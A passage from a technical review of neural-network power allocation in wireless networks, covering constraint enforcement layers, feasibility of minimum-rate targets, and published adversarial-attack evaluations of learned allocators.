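$$-R(\mathbf p)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\max(g(\mathbf p),0)\big\rVert^2,$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much violations matter. The square introduces a bias. Suppose each milliwatt above the budget improves the objective by $c$. An overrun of $v$ then changes the loss by $-cv+\lambda v^2$, which is lowest at $v=c/(2\lambda)$, so for any finite $\lambda$ the loss favours a small overrun. A penalty proportional to $v$ itself removes this bias once $\lambda$ exceeds $c$. Neither version controls individual outputs, because training minimises an average over many examples and fits none of them perfectly.

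Alizadeh and Tabassum (2023), in *Power Control with QoS Guarantees*, tested a penalty on a problem that requires a minimum rate for every user. Their network, PNet, met the power budget through its output layer, so the penalty covered only missed rates. They set the penalty weight $\lambda$ to 1,000 for one type of simulated channel and 10,000 for another, and kept the version of the network with the fewest violations. PNet still missed minimum rates, more often as the number of users grew, and much more often on channels with path loss and shadowing than on purely random ones. Chen, She and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Resource Allocation in Interference-limited Multi-Channel Wireless Networks*, also report that penalties with hand-tuned weights often fail to deliver minimum rates. Penalties are attractive because they are fast, adding no work after training.

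Primal-dual training sets the penalty weights automatically. Each constraint has its own weight, called a multiplier. Training alternates between improving the neural network under the current multipliers and updating the multipliers, which rise for constraints the network violates and fall, though never below zero, for those it meets with a margin. Eisen, Zhang and colleagues developed this approach for wireless networks in *Learning Optimal Resource Allocations in Wireless Systems* (2018). Their version can estimate gradients from measured performance, so it does not need a formula for the rates.

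Eisen and colleagues use one multiplier per constraint, and their constraints apply to averages over all channels. A network that transmits 400 mW on half its layouts and 600 mW on the other half therefore meets an average budget of 500 mW. Averages suit rates under fast fading, where users mainly notice long-term throughput, but not a transmitter's maximum power. Their formulation puts limits that must hold at every moment into a separate set, which the network must satisfy by design.

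For constraints on averages, they bound how much the approach can lose. Let $V^*$ be the best achievable objective and $D^*$ the value that the primal-dual problem attains with the best multipliers $\boldsymbol\lambda^*$. Then

$$V^*-\lVert\boldsymbol\lambda^*\rVert_1L\epsilon\;\le\;D^*\;\le\;V^*,\qquad\lVert\boldsymbol\lambda^*\rVert_1\le\frac{V^*-V_0}{s}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average error with which the network can approximate any allocation rule, and $L$ bounds how sensitive performance is to the allocation. $V_0$ is the objective of some rule that meets every constraint with slack $s$. When the constraints can barely be met, $s$ is small and the bound becomes loose. The bound also applies to the best multipliers and weights, but training reaches only a stationary point.

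A multiplier network extends the idea from averages to individual channels. In *Adversarial Training*, Liu and Yang (2025) describe a second neural network that takes the same input as the allocator and outputs a multiplier for each constraint on each channel, which sets how heavily training penalizes violating that constraint. The two networks are trained together, but only the allocator is needed afterwards. The constraints then hold "with high probability", but not always. Alizadeh and Tabassum attribute the remaining violations to errors in the multiplier network's outputs. Chen and colleagues claim that their primal-dual training of a graph neural network ensures the minimum rates, but no training method can ensure them on a new channel without a further step that checks or corrects the output.

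In *Feasibility-Aware Learning-to-Optimize for Wireless Resource Allocation*, Zhang and Sun (2025) warn that primal-dual training is sensitive to step sizes and to how often each network updates, and that it uses more memory. Liu and Yang point out that the power budget does not depend on the channel, so a projection can enforce it without a multiplier network.

### Enforcing the budget exactly

A bounded output layer makes violations impossible by construction. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so multiplying its result by 500 mW keeps each output within that limit. Like clipping, this is not enough for a shared budget, since five sigmoids could still hand out up to 2,500 mW. A softmax layer limits the sum instead. With raw outputs $r_0,\dots,r_K$, it sets

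$$\rho_k=P_{\max}\,\frac{e^{r_k}}{e^{r_0}+\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{r_i}},\qquad k=1,\dots,K.$$

The extra output $r_0$ represents unused power. Without it, every base station would always transmit at its full budget, but the max-product optimum requires only one to do so. The layer assigns every user a positive power, so no user is switched off. It computes six exponentials and a few multiplications, and because it is differentiable, the network can be trained with the budget enforced.

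Koc and colleagues' network uses a sigmoid differently, to predict each user's power as a fraction of the largest power. A formula then turns these fractions into powers that meet the total limit.

When the outputs of an existing network such as M1 or M2 exceed the budget, the base station can scale them down without changing the network's weights. Suppose the network returns 190, 130, 110, 70 and 40 mW, a total of 540 mW. Multiplying each power by 500/540 gives about 176, 120, 102, 65 and 37 mW, which add up to the 500 mW budget. Each user's signal becomes 0.33 dB weaker, but interference from the same base station shrinks too, so the SINR falls by no more than 0.33 dB and each user loses at most 0.11 bit/s/Hz. Users in other cells gain slightly. Each base station can do this alone, since the budget limits only its own powers.

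Rescaling therefore easily repairs an overrun, but it does not correct a wrong split of power between users. Suppose the solver's powers for the same layout are 175, 120, 100, 65 and 40 mW, and the network returns 190, 130, 110, 60 and 10 mW. The total is exactly 500 mW, so rescaling changes nothing, yet the fifth user's signal is 6 dB too weak. For the same reason, rescaling stops an attacker from pushing a cell over its budget but not from lowering its users' rates (see the section on hardening).

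Setting negative outputs to zero before rescaling produces a feasible allocation but switches those users off, which is the worst possible result for the max-product objective. Raising any output below a small positive minimum to that minimum before rescaling avoids this.

Projection replaces an infeasible output with the closest feasible one, usually by straight-line distance in milliwatts. In the 540 mW example, projection takes 8 mW from every user, leaving 182, 122, 102, 62 and 32 mW. The user with the most power loses 0.19 dB and the user with the least loses 0.97 dB. The product of the five powers drops to 59% of its original value, compared with 68% after rescaling. Taking the same amount from everyone always makes the split more unequal, so rescaling is simpler and better than projection for a max-product objective.

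### Minimum rates and the feasibility condition

Operators may also want to promise each user a minimum rate, called a quality-of-service (QoS) constraint. Since a user's rate depends only on its SINR, a minimum rate is equivalent to a target SINR.

Consider two links that share a frequency. Each has a gain of 1 from its own transmitter and 0.2 from the other one, and the noise power is 0.1. If both transmit at power $p$, each has an SINR of $p/(0.1+0.2p)$. To reach a target $\tau$, each needs

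$$p=\frac{0.1\,\tau}{1-0.2\,\tau}.$$

| Target SINR | Power needed per link |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.0 |
| 4.9 | 24.5 |
| 5 | none is enough |

The required power grows without limit as the SINR target approaches 5, because each link must overcome interference that grows with the other's power. If each transmitter has a maximum power of 1, the highest SINR both links can reach at once is 3.33.

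The same reasoning works for any number of links. Let $G_{kj}$ be the gain from transmitter $j$ to receiver $k$, and $\tau_k$ the target for link $k$. The targets require

$$\mathbf p\ge\mathbf B\mathbf p+\mathbf u,\qquad B_{kj}=\frac{\tau_kG_{kj}}{G_{kk}}\ \ (j\ne k),\quad B_{kk}=0,\qquad u_k=\frac{\tau_k\sigma^2}{G_{kk}}.$$

The vector $\mathbf u$ is the power each link would need against noise alone, and $\mathbf B\mathbf p$ is the extra power it needs against interference. That extra power causes more interference, which requires more power again, so the total is $\mathbf u+\mathbf B\mathbf u+\mathbf B^2\mathbf u+\cdots$. The sum is finite exactly when the spectral radius of $\mathbf B$, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, is below 1. In that case the smallest powers that meet every target are

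$$\mathbf p_{\min}=(\mathbf I-\mathbf B)^{-1}\mathbf u.$$

For the two links, the spectral radius is $0.2\tau$, which is 0.4 at a target of 2 and reaches 1 at a target of 5.

Every allocation that meets the targets gives each link at least as much power as $\mathbf p_{\min}$ does. The problem therefore has a solution if and only if $\mathbf p_{\min}$ respects the power limits. Alizadeh and Tabassum applied this test separately to each frequency channel and then checked each base station's total power.

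In the running case, the entries of $\mathbf B$ would be the average interference gains $b$ divided by the signal gains $a$ and multiplied by the targets, with a diagonal entry for each user's own signal fluctuations. Solving the system of 20 equations takes about 2,700 multiplications, fewer than one pass through M1 requires. But a system built around M1 and M2 does not have $a$ and $b$, so it would have to estimate them again before it could check a minimum rate.

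### Projection and correction for minimum rates

Rescaling cannot reliably enforce minimum rates. Suppose each of the two links has a target SINR of 2 and a maximum power of 1, and the network returns powers of 0.6 and 0.2. The first link has an SINR of 4.3 and the second only 0.9. Scaling up both powers by the same factor reduces the effect of noise but leaves their ratio unchanged, and at that ratio the second link's SINR can never exceed 1.67.

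Projection can change the ratio between the powers. Each target is a linear constraint on the powers, which for the second link is $p_2\ge0.2+0.4p_1$. The closest point that satisfies it is roughly $p_1=0.52$ and $p_2=0.41$, where the first link has an SINR of 2.9 and the second exactly 2. The total rate there is 3.53 bit/s/Hz, while letting both links transmit at full power would give 4.23 and also meet both targets. Projection misses this better allocation because it stops at the nearest point on the edge of the feasible set.

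Alizadeh and Tabassum built two networks that enforce minimum rates in this way. DIPNet's last layer solves the projection as a quadratic program, which minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints. The implicit function theorem supplies the layer's derivatives, so training accounts for the projection. DEPNet repeats a correction step that reduces the constraint violation. During training it takes five gradient steps, which take little compute to differentiate. In use it takes up to 100 steps of Newton's method, which also uses second derivatives and converges faster. About 10 steps were usually enough after training, compared with 20 before training, because the trained network's initial outputs were close to the feasible set.

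They simulated single-antenna base stations with several frequency channels each and compared both networks with geometric programming. Each entry gives the total rate in Mbit/s and the time per layout.

| Base stations | Users | Minimum rate (Mbit/s) | DIPNet | DEPNet | Geometric programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 243 in 2.7 ms | 245 in 0.5 ms | 244 in 0.22 s |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 56 in 2.9 ms | 57 in 0.7 ms | 68 in 0.53 s |
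| 4 | 20 | 5 | 510 in 4.1 ms | 515 in 3.1 ms | 570 in 7.9 s |
| 6 | 24 | 2.5 | 398 in 6.1 ms | 400 in 5.8 ms | 467 in 36 s |

Neither network violated the constraints on the test data, but DEPNet lost 10% to 16% of the total rate in the three cases with the larger gaps. Alizadeh and Tabassum attribute this to projection, which tends to end at the boundary of the feasible set. When they used DIPNet's output as the starting point for the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which searches within that set, the result beat geometric programming on every dataset. This combination took longer than either network alone but less time than geometric programming, especially with many users. The network can do better because their geometric program relies on an approximation that is accurate only at high SINR. They solved that program with a general-purpose modelling package on a desktop computer, so a solver written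 for this problem would probably narrow the difference in speed.

DEPNet adapts DC3 (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021), a method designed for problems with both equality and inequality constraints. The network returns only some of the variables. A completion step calculates the rest from the equalities, and a correction step repairs violated inequalities without breaking the equalities.

Suppose a base station has to transmit exactly 500 mW in total and the network returns four powers of 190, 130, 110 and 90 mW. Completion sets the fifth to −20 mW. Correction then lowers the other four along the gradient of the squared violation, and completion recalculates the fifth. With a step size of 0.1, the fifth power goes from −20 to −4, −0.8 and −0.16 mW, approaching zero but never reaching it. With a step size of 0.001, it is still −18.5 mW after ten steps. Alizadeh and Tabassum found that DEPNet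 was also sensitive to step size. Gradient steps that were too large or too small made no progress, and only Newton's method removed every violation.

In tests by Donti and colleagues on convex problems with 100 variables, DC3 met all constraints to the two decimal places reported, with objectives about 11% worse than the optimum on average. The objective depended heavily on including the correction in training. When they applied the correction only afterwards, the objective worsened to −1.39, compared with an optimum of −15.05 (lower is better). DC3 was also about nine times slower than OSQP, a solver specialised for such problems, under the assumption, generous to OSQP, that it could run all test problems in parallel. An enforcement layer can therefore cancel the time saved by using a network.

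DC3 did better on a harder problem, deciding how much each generator in an electrical grid should produce. It ran about ten times faster than the solver and came within 0.22% of the solver's cost on 97 of 100 test cases. On the other three, its costs were up to 5.5% below the optimum, which is possible only because it slightly violated constraints. Zhang and Sun write that enough correction steps consistently give a feasible output from any starting point, but Donti and colleagues claim guaranteed convergence only for linear constraints and only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Minimum SINRs and power budgets are linear constraints, but a minimum energy efficiency is not. DEPNet handled a minimum energy efficiency in simulation with 300 Newton steps instead of 100.

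### Newer enforcement layers

More recent methods try to make enforcement faster or less dependent on tuning. In *Πnet*, Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025) compute the projection by splitting the feasible set into two simpler ones, a flat surface defined by equations and a box defined by upper and lower limits. Projecting onto either is easy, and the Douglas-Rachford algorithm combines the two projections until they agree. They report training times and solution quality orders of magnitude better than those of earlier learned methods. The constraints may depend on the input, as minimum rates do, but they must be convex. After a finite number of iterations, the equations hold exactly but the limits hold only approximately. A builder can allow for this by projecting onto slightly tighter limits. For example, using a budget of 499 mW instead of 500 mW reduces the available power by less than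 0.01 dB.

Other layers avoid iteration. RAYEN, from 2023, draws a line from a fixed point inside the feasible set to the network's output and stops where the line reaches the boundary. Grontas and colleagues note that this requires a lot of computation in advance and a feasible set that does not depend on the input, so it suits a power budget but not minimum rates. Gauge mapping reshapes a box of possible outputs into the feasible set. Zhang and Sun say it mainly suits bounded linear constraints. To handle nonlinear ones, they present HoP, in which the network predicts a direction and a distance.

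Schneider and Kuhn's *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) uses a layer that maps every output strictly inside the feasible set, which helps training. In power allocation, however, the max-product optimum lies on the boundary, so the layer can approach it but never return it. *SLP-ProbHard* (2026) lists further methods, including HardNet, whose constraint layer provably still lets networks approximate any suitable function, and FSNet, which builds the search for a feasible point into training.

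Few of these layers have been tested in wireless networks. Grontas and colleagues demonstrated Πnet on planning the motion of several vehicles. Zhang and Sun's wireless benchmark is a weighted sum-rate problem with minimum rates.

### Errors in the channel estimate

A layer that enforces minimum rates enforces them for the channels it receives as input, which may differ from the real ones. At power 0.33 each, the two links reach their target SINR of 2 if the cross gain is 0.2. If the cross gain is actually 0.25, they reach only 1.82, although the layer detected no violation. Reaching the target at a cross gain of 0.25 would require a power of 0.4 each, 20% more.

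Alizadeh and Tabassum found that constraint violations returned when they added errors to the channel estimates, and became more frequent as the errors grew. They then made the networks project their outputs onto the constraints for an approximate worst-case channel within the error range. This removed all violations for small errors and reduced them for larger ones. The section on changed radio conditions covers results on entirely new types of channel.

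### When no allocation meets the demands

An output layer can enforce the constraints only if some allocation satisfies them. At a target SINR of 5, the first link's power must be at least 0.5 higher than the second's, and the second's must be at least 0.5 higher than the first's. No pair of powers meets both conditions, so neither more training nor a different output layer would produce a valid allocation.

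When no output can satisfy all the constraints, a quadratic program has no solution, so the software reports an error. Πnet assumes that the feasible set is not empty. A correction method may be worse, because it returns a compromise without any warning. For the two links, the squared violation of the linear constraints is smallest whenever both powers are equal, at any level. Setting both powers to 0.01 therefore counts as equally good as setting both to 1, although the SINR is about 0.1 in the first case and 3.33 in the second.

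The published violation rates exclude problems that have no feasible allocation. Alizadeh and Tabassum ran the spectral-radius test while preparing their data and kept only layouts with a solution. Donti and colleagues constructed their convex problems so that each had a solution. Their results show that a layer can find a feasible allocation when one exists, but an operator cannot choose which demands arrive. A system with minimum rates therefore has to run the feasibility test before the allocator and needs a rule for handling demands that fail the test.

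One option is admission control, which means refusing or postponing some users. If only one of the two links transmits, it reaches the target SINR of 5 at a power of 0.5, and the other has to wait or move to another frequency. Taking turns on the same frequency would not meet the target rate of 2.58 bit/s/Hz. Each link would have an SINR of 10 at full power but transmit only half the time, so it would average 1.73 bit/s/Hz, less than the 2.12 it gets when both transmit together at full power.

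The other option is to relax the targets. Multiplying every target SINR by the same factor multiplies the spectral radius by that factor. With a spectral radius of 1.6, the links can reach less than 1/1.6, or 62.5%, of their targets even with unlimited power. Power limits lower that share further. Repeating the feasibility test with different factors finds the highest feasible factor. Alizadeh and Tabassum describe an earlier method that relaxes targets individually. It adds an allowance to each minimum rate and trains the network to keep the allowances small while maximising the total rate. This protects users at the edge of a cell but somewhat lowers the total rate.

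Choosing which users to refuse is harder than detecting that some must be refused. With 20 users there are about a million possible groups to admit, so a practical system might remove one user at a time, such as the one causing the most interference, and check again whether the remaining users can all be served. The operator also has to decide who takes priority, for instance emergency calls. Without such a rule, a network trained to maximize total rate with a penalty for violating constraints will usually leave out the users with the weakest channels.

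## Testing with deliberately altered inputs

Tests on ordinary layouts show how a learned allocator performs when nobody tampers with its input. To test it against tampering, an evaluator searches for an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the input that makes the output as bad as possible. The search is called a white-box attack if it uses the network's weights and a black-box attack if it does not.

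The methods come from image classification, where an attack succeeds if it changes the label. A power allocator returns numbers that are always slightly wrong, so the evaluator first has to choose a quantity to push up or down. Manoj and colleagues chose the total power that the network assigns in one cell,

$$T_j(\mathbf x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\rho_{jk}(\mathbf x),$$

and tried to push it above the 500 mW budget. They also limited the size of the change, so that no coordinate moved by more than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.2$ m, a user can appear up to 28 cm from the original position, because both of its coordinates may shift.

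### One step along the gradient

The gradient of $T_j$ has 40 entries, one per coordinate. Each gives the number of milliwatts by which the total rises per metre of shift. Backpropagation, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, also supplies this gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) then moves every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the total:

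$$\boldsymbol\eta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf x}T_j(\mathbf x)\big).$$

For example, a network with three inputs might predict a total of 495 mW and have gradient entries of 20, −15 and 5 mW per metre. With $\epsilon=0.2$ m, FGSM adds 0.2 × (20 + 15 + 5) = 8 mW, raising the total to 503 mW. Random shifts of the same length usually add less, and only two of the eight possible combinations of signs add more than 5 mW.

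Random shifts are the control in these experiments. Manoj and colleagues move each coordinate by exactly $\epsilon$ in a random direction, so any difference between attack and control comes from the choice of directions. For small shifts, FGSM raises the total by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. A random shift typically raises or lowers it by $\epsilon$ times the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If all 40 entries are equally large, the FGSM change is $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3, times the typical random change. If only the ten coordinates of the cell's own users matter, and matter equally, it is about 3.2 times as large.

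### Many short steps

The gradient changes from place to place, so a direction that raises the total at the start may lower it 20 cm away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes short steps of length $\alpha$, recalculates the gradient after each, and moves any coordinate that has gone beyond $\epsilon$ back to the limit:

$$\mathbf x_{q+1}=\operatorname{clip}_{\mathbf x,\epsilon}\Big(\mathbf x_q+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla T_j(\mathbf x_q)\big)\Big).$$

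Manoj and colleagues took 40 steps of 1 cm, starting from the original positions. Other versions start from a random point within the limit, so the evaluator can repeat the search and keep the worst result.

The momentum variant, MI-FGSM, takes ten steps of $\epsilon/10$. Each step follows an accumulated direction instead of the latest gradient alone:

$$\mathbf g_{i+1}=\mu\,\mathbf g_i+\frac{\nabla T_j(\mathbf x_i)}{\lVert\nabla T_j(\mathbf x_i)\rVert_1},\qquad\mathbf x_{i+1}=\mathbf x_i+\frac{\epsilon}{10}\operatorname{sign}(\mathbf g_{i+1}).$$

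With $\mu=0.1$, a tenth of the accumulated direction carries over to the next step. The ten steps together cannot exceed $\epsilon$, so clipping is unnecessary.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation in a Massive MIMO* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2021) compared all three attacks on M1 and M2. PGD caused the most budget violations. MI-FGSM caused slightly fewer with a quarter as many gradient calculations, and FGSM caused the fewest. M2 was always more vulnerable than M1 to the two iterative attacks, but not always to FGSM. A test that used only FGSM could therefore have ranked the two networks in the wrong order.

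### One perturbation for every layout

FGSM, MI-FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for each layout, so the attacker has to know where all the users are. Millán Santos and colleagues instead looked for a universal perturbation, a fixed set of 40 shifts that breaks the budget on as many layouts as possible. For example, it might always move the third user of the second cell 20 cm east.

The accumulative method, one of two tried for finding a set of shifts, goes through 1,500 training layouts in turn. Whenever the current shifts don't break the budget on a layout, it finds the smallest FGSM step that does, adds that step to the shifts, and clips the result to $\epsilon$. It finds the smallest step by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes.

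The other method computes the gradient for each of the 1,500 layouts, stacks the gradients as the rows of a matrix, and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to extract the direction they have most in common. The perturbation is $\epsilon$ times the sign of each component of that direction. An implementer has to try both the direction and its opposite, because PCA does not determine which one raises the total. The PCA method made the network exceed the budget more often than the accumulative method did, and took 358 seconds per cell compared with 2,886.

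An attacker can do this work in advance, whereas PGD has to run after the users' positions are known. Millán Santos and colleagues report 95 seconds per cell for PGD and 2 seconds for FGSM. If those times cover all 500 test layouts, PGD takes about 0.19 seconds per layout. In that time, a user travelling at 30 m/s moves nearly 6 m.

An attacker who can train a substitute network, called a surrogate, can use any of these methods without the real network's weights. The attacker computes the perturbation on the surrogate and applies it to the real network. If the perturbation still works, the attack is said to transfer.

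### White-box results on M1 and M2

Manoj and colleagues ran most of their white-box tests twice, first for their 2021 paper and again for a longer one in 2022. The table gives the share of outputs that exceeded the budget under PGD and under random shifts of the same size. A dash means the paper's text gives no figure.

| Network | Precoder | Shift per coordinate | Random, 2021 | PGD, 2021 | Random, 2022 | PGD, 2022 |
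|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | M-MMSE | 0.2 m | 7% | 63% | under 5% | 58% |
| M1 | M-MMSE | 0.3 m | – | 85% | – | – |
| M1 | MR | 0.3 m | 2% | 46% | under 2% | 48% |
| M1 | MR | 0.4 m | 5% | 67% | – | – |
| M2 | M-MMSE | 0.2 m | 8% | 90% | 18% | 91% |
| M2 | MR | 0.1 m | 4% | 47% | – | – |
| M2 | MR | 0.2 m | 9% | 85% | – | – |
| M2 | MR | 0.3 m | – | – | 15% | 96% |

In every row, the crafted shifts have a far larger effect than random ones, so both networks respond strongly to input shifts in particular directions. M2 exceeds its power budget more often than M1, and networks trained for M-MMSE precoding exceed theirs more often than those trained for MR.

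The summary figures in both papers are lower than those in the table. The abstract of the 2021 paper gives a maximum of 86%, but its results section reports 90%. The introduction of the 2022 paper gives 85%, but its results include 91% and 96%. Neither paper explains the difference. The lower figures may refer to M2 with MR precoding at 0.2 m, since they are close to the 85% reported for that case, or they may come from earlier runs. The figures in the results sections are more useful because the network, precoder and shift are stated for each.

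The two papers' results also differ. Random shifts of 0.2 m made M2 exceed its budget on 8% of outputs in the 2021 paper and 18% in the 2022 paper. Each rate covers 2,000 outputs (500 layouts in four cells), so a gap of ten percentage points is too large to be chance. The team may have retrained the networks or drawn new test layouts. In either case, a rate measured on one trained copy would be a poor guide to another copy of the same design.

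The rates describe an attack on one cell at a time. For each layout, the team computed four perturbations, one aimed at each cell's network, and tested each only on that network. All four networks share the same input, so an attacker who falsified the positions once would have to pick one cell to target, and any effect on the other three would be incidental. The 91% for M2 is therefore the chance of pushing a chosen cell over its budget. A single falsification would probably push a smaller share of the cells over their budgets.

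### Transfer and universal perturbations

Attacks computed on network M1 also worked on network M2 when both were trained for MR precoding. In the 2021 tests, these attacks made M2 exceed its power budget on 25% of outputs with shifts of 0.2 m, up to 44% with 0.3 m and up to 59% with 0.4 m. Random shifts did so on 9% of outputs with 0.2 m and 22% with 0.4 m. The 2022 results for the attacks were similar, at 26% with 0.2 m and about 45% with 0.3 m.

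With M-MMSE precoding, the 2021 attacks transferred no better than random shifts. PGD and random shifts both had success rates of 9% at 0.2 m and 11% at 0.3 m, and at 0.4 m PGD reached 13% and random shifts 14%. In 2022, Manoj and colleagues found success rates of 20% to 30% for the same precoder at 0.3 m, with FGSM succeeding more often than the iterative attacks. Iterative attacks follow the surrogate's irregularities more closely, which may be why they transferred less well. In the other direction, from M2 to M1, success rates stayed below 10% for both precoders at shifts of up to 0.3 m, and crafted shifts did little better than random ones. Manoj and colleagues warn against generalising from only two networks.

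Universal perturbations did better against M1. Millán Santos and colleagues report success rates of up to 60% when they computed the perturbation on M1 itself and up to 40% when they computed it on M2. The 40% seems to conflict with the figure of under 10% for perturbations computed on M2 separately for each layout. Perturbation size may explain part of the difference, since they tested shifts of up to 1 m per coordinate. Selection may explain another part, because they ran each method about 50 times per cell and kept the perturbation that produced the most infeasible outputs. If they chose it using the same 500 layouts that they used for the reported rate, the rate is somewhat too high. An attacker without access to the real network could not choose a perturbation this way.

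### What an infeasibility rate measures

All three studies left out layouts on which either network exceeded the budget before the attack, so an operator could see more violations than the reported rates suggest. If a network exceeds its budget on 30% of layouts without an attack, and an attack succeeds on 58% of the rest, the network would exceed its budget on about 71% of layouts under attack, with the attack causing 41 of those percentage points.

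A larger problem is that the rate depends on how close the network's outputs already are to the budget. The optimal allocation uses the full 500 mW in at least one cell, so an accurate network often predicts totals just below the limit. If one network predicts 499 mW and another predicts 480 mW for a cell whose optimal total is 500 mW, a perturbation that raises both totals by 5 mW pushes only the first over the budget, even though the first is more accurate and no more sensitive.

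Millán Santos and colleagues say that networks for M-MMSE precoding fail more often because they learn the allocation better. Their power totals are much closer to the budget, so a smaller increase puts them over it. The same reasoning may apply to M2, which is more accurate than M1. Manoj and colleagues attribute M2's vulnerability to its larger number of parameters, but the attack success rate alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Reporting the change in total power, in milliwatts, would distinguish between them, because that change doesn't depend on how close the total already was to the budget.

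Neither paper by Manoj and colleagues reports how far the outputs exceeded the budget, so readers cannot tell from the success rates how many overruns a transmitter might tolerate and how many would force it to cut off or distort its signal.

Even a large overrun of the total power limit may do no harm if the base station rescales its outputs. Tuna, Kadan and Karaçay (2023) rejected total power as a target for this reason in *Practical Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Driven Power Allocation in a Distributed MIMO Network*. Judging attacks by total power can also miss harm. A perturbation that moves 20 mW from a user who had 40 mW to another user counts as a failed attack because the total stays the same, but if the first user had an SINR of 3, halving its power cuts its rate by about a third.

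### Ordinary positioning error

Manoj and colleagues kept $\epsilon$ below 0.5 m so that a base station could not distinguish the attack from ordinary satellite positioning error. But this also means the network has to cope with random errors much larger than the noise in the control.

Ordinary positioning error does not hinder an attacker who alters the coordinates just before they enter the network, because the attacker can compute the gradient at the reported positions. It is a serious obstacle for an attacker who interferes with satellite reception at the phones, because a crafted shift of 20 cm would mostly disappear in receiver errors of a metre or more, which the attacker could not predict.

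The square-root rule from the section on FGSM gives a rough estimate of the effect of ordinary error alone. If all 40 coordinates matter equally and the network responds almost linearly, random errors of about 1.3 m per coordinate typically change the predicted total by as much as a crafted shift of 0.2 m. Roughly half of those changes would be increases. The reported controls also suggest that random error matters. With MR precoding, random shifts made 4% of M2's outputs infeasible at 0.1 m, 9% at 0.2 m and 22% at 0.4 m. At realistic errors, M2 could well exceed its budget often even without an attacker, and a noise test at 1 to 3 m would show whether it does.

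### Attacks that aim at user rates

Manoj and colleagues measured rates in one test. The attacker tried to lower the total power in each cell instead of raising it, and could shift each coordinate by 0.5 m. The target was M1 with MR precoding. Without an attack, the sum of all users' spectral efficiencies was at least 50 bit/s/Hz on half of the layouts. It reached that level on 20% of layouts under FGSM and 18% under PGD. The median fell by about 5 bit/s/Hz, or 10%.

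That loss is probably not the largest possible. Reducing total power is only an indirect way to lower rates, because lowering every power by the same factor also lowers interference. An attack that followed the gradient of the rates themselves might lower them further. PGD may also have been limited by its step settings. If the team kept the settings from its other tests, 40 steps of 1 cm could move a coordinate by only 0.4 m, while FGSM used the full 0.5 m.

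The solver did not receive the same false positions, but even these larger shifts change a user's average gain by no more than about 8%, so the network probably accounts for almost all of the 5 bit/s/Hz loss.

*Adversarial Attacks against Deep Learning Based Power Control in Wireless Communications* (2021) describes an earlier attack that directly targets user rates. The attacked network is at the base station and divides power among orthogonal subcarriers, which are narrow frequency channels that don't interfere with each other. The perturbation follows the gradient of the lowest user rate. Even small perturbations reduced rates much more than the benchmark attack did.

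### Distributed MIMO, with the solver under attack too

Tuna and colleagues at Ericsson Research simulated 16 single-antenna radio units that jointly serve four users in a 500 m by 500 m area. A central neural network that imitates a max-min fairness solver takes the 64 large-scale fading coefficients as input and returns 64 power coefficients. The attack is designed to lower the sum of the users' spectral efficiencies.

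Tuna and colleagues also limit what the attacker knows and controls. A compromised radio unit can alter only its own measurements, and a malicious phone can distort only its own pilots. The attacker fills in the unknown coefficients with values from other samples, producing many versions of the input that share the known entries. An iterative attack on a surrogate model then gives a direction for each version, and PCA extracts what those directions have in common. The attacker tests both this direction and its opposite. The pseudocode keeps the one with the higher total rate, which contradicts the paper's stated aim. This is presumably a slip that anyone reusing the pseudocode should correct.

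The attack lowered rates more than Gaussian noise did in every case, and more so as the attacker controlled more radio units or phones. Designing the attack on a surrogate network made it only slightly less effective than designing it on the real one. Energy efficiency fell by more than 8% when the attacker compromised half of the radio units and altered coefficients by up to 8 dB.

Tuna and colleagues also measured the analytical solution under attack, which the studies of M1 and M2 did not, and found that it got worse too. This is expected because an 8 dB error changes the channel gain by a factor of 6.3, and no algorithm can allocate power well from measurements that wrong. Some of the damage is therefore input loss, which replacing the network with a solver would not prevent.

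They chose 8 dB because it equals the standard deviation of shadowing in their simulation. A single coefficient deviates by more than that about 32% of the time, so they consider such an attack very hard to detect. But 32% is the probability for one coefficient. An attacker who controls all the inputs can move all 64 by the full 8 dB at once, which would be far rarer by chance and would appear as a sudden jump in averages that normally change slowly.

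### Learned schedulers and graph networks

Testing reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, requires a different target because there are no correct answers to compare with. Ergu and colleagues attacked such a network in an open radio access network with FGSM and with an iterative method of their own, which repeats gradient-sign steps within a fixed limit until the network's decision changes. The iterative attack cut the share of successful allocations from 82.58% to 22.26%. FGSM cut it only to 82.01%, so a one-step test would again have missed most of the weakness.

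Ergu and colleagues' headline 40% drop in user data rates applies only to low-latency traffic, where the rate fell from 0.05 to 0.03 Mbit/s. Both rates are rounded, so the true drop could be from about 22% to 55%. The 30% drop for broadband users, from 3.39 to 2.36 Mbit/s, is more reliable. For sensors and other machines, the paper gives drops of 26% and 22%, but the listed fall from 0.14 to 0.12 Mbit/s is at most 21%, even allowing for rounding. The paper compares the attack with FGSM but reports no test with random input changes of equal size, so it is unclear how much of the damage noise would have caused.

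Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beam Hopping Low Earth Orbit Satellite Resource Allocation for Differentiated Services*, used reinforcement learning to train a network that chooses which areas to serve with up to eight satellite beams and how much power to give each beam. They altered the link gains by up to 10% using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an iterative version of it, and projected gradient descent (PGD) with random starting points. These attacks barely changed the reward, which combines the scheduler's objectives.

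Zheng and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the network also uses queue lengths, user positions and the remaining service time, which the attack did not change. Second, it selects the top-ranked beams, so a small change matters only if it alters which beams those are. The power shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose samples always add up to one, so an attack cannot push the total over the limit.

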